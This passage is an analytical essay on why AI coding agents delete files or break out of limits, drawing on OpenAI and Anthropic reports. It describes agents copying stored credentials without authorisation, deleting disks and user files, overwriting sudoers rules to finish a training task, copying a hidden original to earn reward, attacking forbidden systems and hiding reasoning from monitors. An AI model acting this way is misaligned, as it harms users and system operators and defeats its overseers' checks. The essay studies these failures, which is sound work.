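Neither statement is specifically about deletion, which is only one of the kinds of serious misbehaviour that OpenAI counts. In one of its examples of persistence, nothing was deleted. A user had asked Sol to keep a data pipeline running, and a job on another machine couldn't read its files in the cloud. Sol searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied them to that machine and restarted the job, all without the user's authorisation. The PocketOS agent searched for a token in much the same way, then used it to delete a disk.

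According to OpenAI's technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, the agents involved were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security problems. No model had ever solved 198 of them (22%), yet 93% of the problems the agents discussed on their unauthorised message board were among these 198. An agent's chance of joining the board could also rise with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed it. OpenAI concluded that its models rarely gave up and turned to more out-of-bounds methods the longer they worked.

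This is fairly strong evidence that persistence on very hard tasks leads agents to break rules, particularly because OpenAI itself set the amount of reasoning, but it isn't evidence about deletion. An internal research model drove most of the activity, the agents ran without their usual safeguards, and their task was to break into systems.

If agents have learned to skip checks to save time, the skipped checks should be most common in short, routine jobs. If the damage comes from persistence instead, it should follow an obstacle and become more likely as difficulty and effort increase. OpenAI's figures fit the persistence explanation.

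In some of the public cases, the agent faced an obstacle before it took the destructive action. The PocketOS agent had hit a credential mismatch, and Sol couldn't find the virtual machines that the user had named. But in Joey Kudish's case, Sol had already finished the task when it began the clean-up that deleted his files, so it had no obstacle left to overcome.

The finding about reasoning effort can also be reconciled with Anthropic's experiments on Mythos Preview, in which the model acted destructively more often when it deliberated less. A model can use extra reasoning to check what a command will affect or to find a way around whatever is blocking it, and a higher effort setting doesn't determine which it does.

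### Tasks that could be solved only by breaking out

OpenAI found one source of agents' persistence in training tasks that didn't work as intended. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and make its "updated" time read noon on 22 April 2025, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, discovered that its browser ran with administrator privileges, and used them to overwrite `/etc/sudoers.d`, where Linux keeps rules about who may act as administrator. It then changed the post's time and received a positive reward.

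OpenAI presents this as probing, but it is also the closest thing in the company's disclosures to a reward for damaging something outside the task. Overwriting those rules on a shared server could lock out the people who run it. In the training container, nobody else needed the rules, so the agent received its reward and the damage had no consequences.

In another task, the agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a flaw that let it write files into the environment that stored the original. It then copied the original into its answer and was rewarded for that too. OpenAI says it tries to fix such tasks, but that unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration errors make it hard to catch them all at the scale of its training.

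OpenAI then reviewed the written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the research model. The model probed out-of-bounds infrastructure more often as the run went on. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit of going out of bounds. It is much better evidence than a comparison between two released models, because it follows a single model through its training and OpenAI can point to attempts that earned rewards for the behaviour. The review doesn't show whether the model also became quicker to delete things.

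During OpenAI's training run, the overall rate at which agents sent each other unauthorised messages stayed roughly flat, but the more serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply. It is therefore too simple to say that training made these agents worse.

Anthropic also regards faulty training environments as large contributors to misbehaviour. One of its examples, in which Mythos 5 reset other accounts' data, comes close to destructive action. But Anthropic's statement covers many kinds of misbehaviour and gives no separate figure for deletion.

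A tendency that grows in training may also remain mostly unseen in a product. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI kept its models' training the same but gave them the standing instructions and harness that Codex customers get. The models' tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure fell to less than 1% of what it was with the plainer prompts used in research.

OpenAI has also raised the possibility that some careless behaviour comes from models wrongly believing they are in a toy environment. It gives this as a reason to monitor how models reason about being tested, not as an explanation of any particular deletion.

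### Changes to training after the incidents

The first measures OpenAI announced after the Sol deletions, as Techzine reported them, did not include any change to training. Daily News later reported that OpenAI had added reinforcement learning, but this deserves some caution because Daily News is an anonymous digest and gives no details of the tasks, rewards or results. Even if the report is accurate, it would be hard to tell how much the training helped, because the new check on deletion targets that Renascence describes would reduce file losses even if the model had learned nothing.

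The changes to GPT-6 Astra are better documented. OpenAI says they ranged from what went into the pre-training data (the text a model learns from before reinforcement learning) to how attempts were graded. It had the model work through many examples of how its rules apply in practice, including what common sense looks like for an agent. It also penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they come up in other training tasks. These penalties supply one of the consequences that are missing under the learned carelessness explanation, at least for actions that OpenAI's graders notice.

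Astra did better than Sol in nearly every comparison that OpenAI published, including the simulated workplace tasks. In one test, which did not involve deletion, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems and put a second copy of the answer in a neighbouring system that the agent had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs.

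OpenAI says it didn't build training environments to target this test. If so, Astra's restraint extended to a temptation it hadn't been trained to resist, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex's care with a user's edits didn't extend to cleaning up the same project. Penalising unauthorised actions across many tasks may teach a broader lesson than rewarding one kind of care. However, Astra often reasoned during this test about whether the problem was intentionally impossible, so it may have behaved well partly because the situation looked contrived.

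OpenAI changed several things between Sol and Astra, and it hasn't published a version of Astra that lacks any one of them. The improvement therefore shows that training can make a model much less destructive, but not which part of the training was responsible. OpenAI's attention to pre-training data is a reminder that models can also learn bad behavior outside reinforcement learning.

### What a fall after training can prove

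OpenAI trained its models to leave users' edits alone, and they became better at it. This improvement doesn't show that earlier training had made them bad at it, because training can reduce a problem that earlier training didn't cause.

The published scores don't show how the model behaved before any reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Suppose the overwrite scores are shares of runs, so that GPT-5.1-Codex failed in 30% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 25%. Suppose also that the simulated user was the only difference between the two. The figures in the first column below are invented, and each row fits the published scores equally well.

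| Failures before coding practice | Failures after ordinary practice | Failures after practice with a simulated user | Effect of ordinary practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 25% | It tripled the failures |
| 30% | 30% | 25% | None |
| 50% | 30% | 25% | It prevented many failures |

For a model to learn carelessness in training, something like the first row has to happen. In the last row, ordinary practice made the model more careful, and the simulated user made it more careful still.

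The first column is hard to fill in because a model with no practice as an agent may give up or break its own tools long before it reaches a user's edit. A low failure rate would then reflect how little the model managed to do. A fairer comparison would test the model at several points during reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did for probing, and count destructive commands as a share of the chances it had to issue one.

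OpenAI may already have most of the necessary records. After the Hugging Face incident, it extended its monitoring of models' reasoning across reinforcement learning for its frontier models, and the monitors look for destructive behaviour, among other things. But counts based on reasoning can mislead, because OpenAI found that Astra became better able to control what appears in its reasoning during reinforcement learning. A falling count could mean that the model had stopped doing something or only that it had stopped writing about it.

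Even a clear rise in deletions during training would not show what in the training had caused it. In the faulty tasks, the agent earned a reward because it went out of bounds. An agent can learn carelessness without such a reward if damage goes unpenalized and checking has some downside. The time-stamp task combined the two, since the agent gained by breaking out and lost nothing by overwriting the administrator rules.

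These problems also have different remedies. Repairing faulty tasks, or rewarding an agent for reporting that it is stuck, removes the incentive to break out of its restrictions but doesn't prevent it from deleting the wrong folder during an easy task. Penalizing damage to unrelated data would apply to easy tasks too, but an agent might still steal a credential if that damaged nothing.

A developer could separate the two causes by continuing the training of one model in four ways:

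| | Damage to bystander data is free | Damage to bystander data lowers the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks left in | Both suspected causes present | Only the reward for breaking out |
| Faulty tasks repaired | Only the missing consequences | Neither cause present |

If persistence were the main problem, repairing the tasks would remove most of the deletions that follow an obstacle. If the main problem were that damage went unpenalised, penalising it would also reduce deletions in routine clean-ups, where the agent faces no obstacle. OpenAI penalised both cheating and unauthorised actions when it trained Astra, so Astra's improvement can't show which of the two mattered more.
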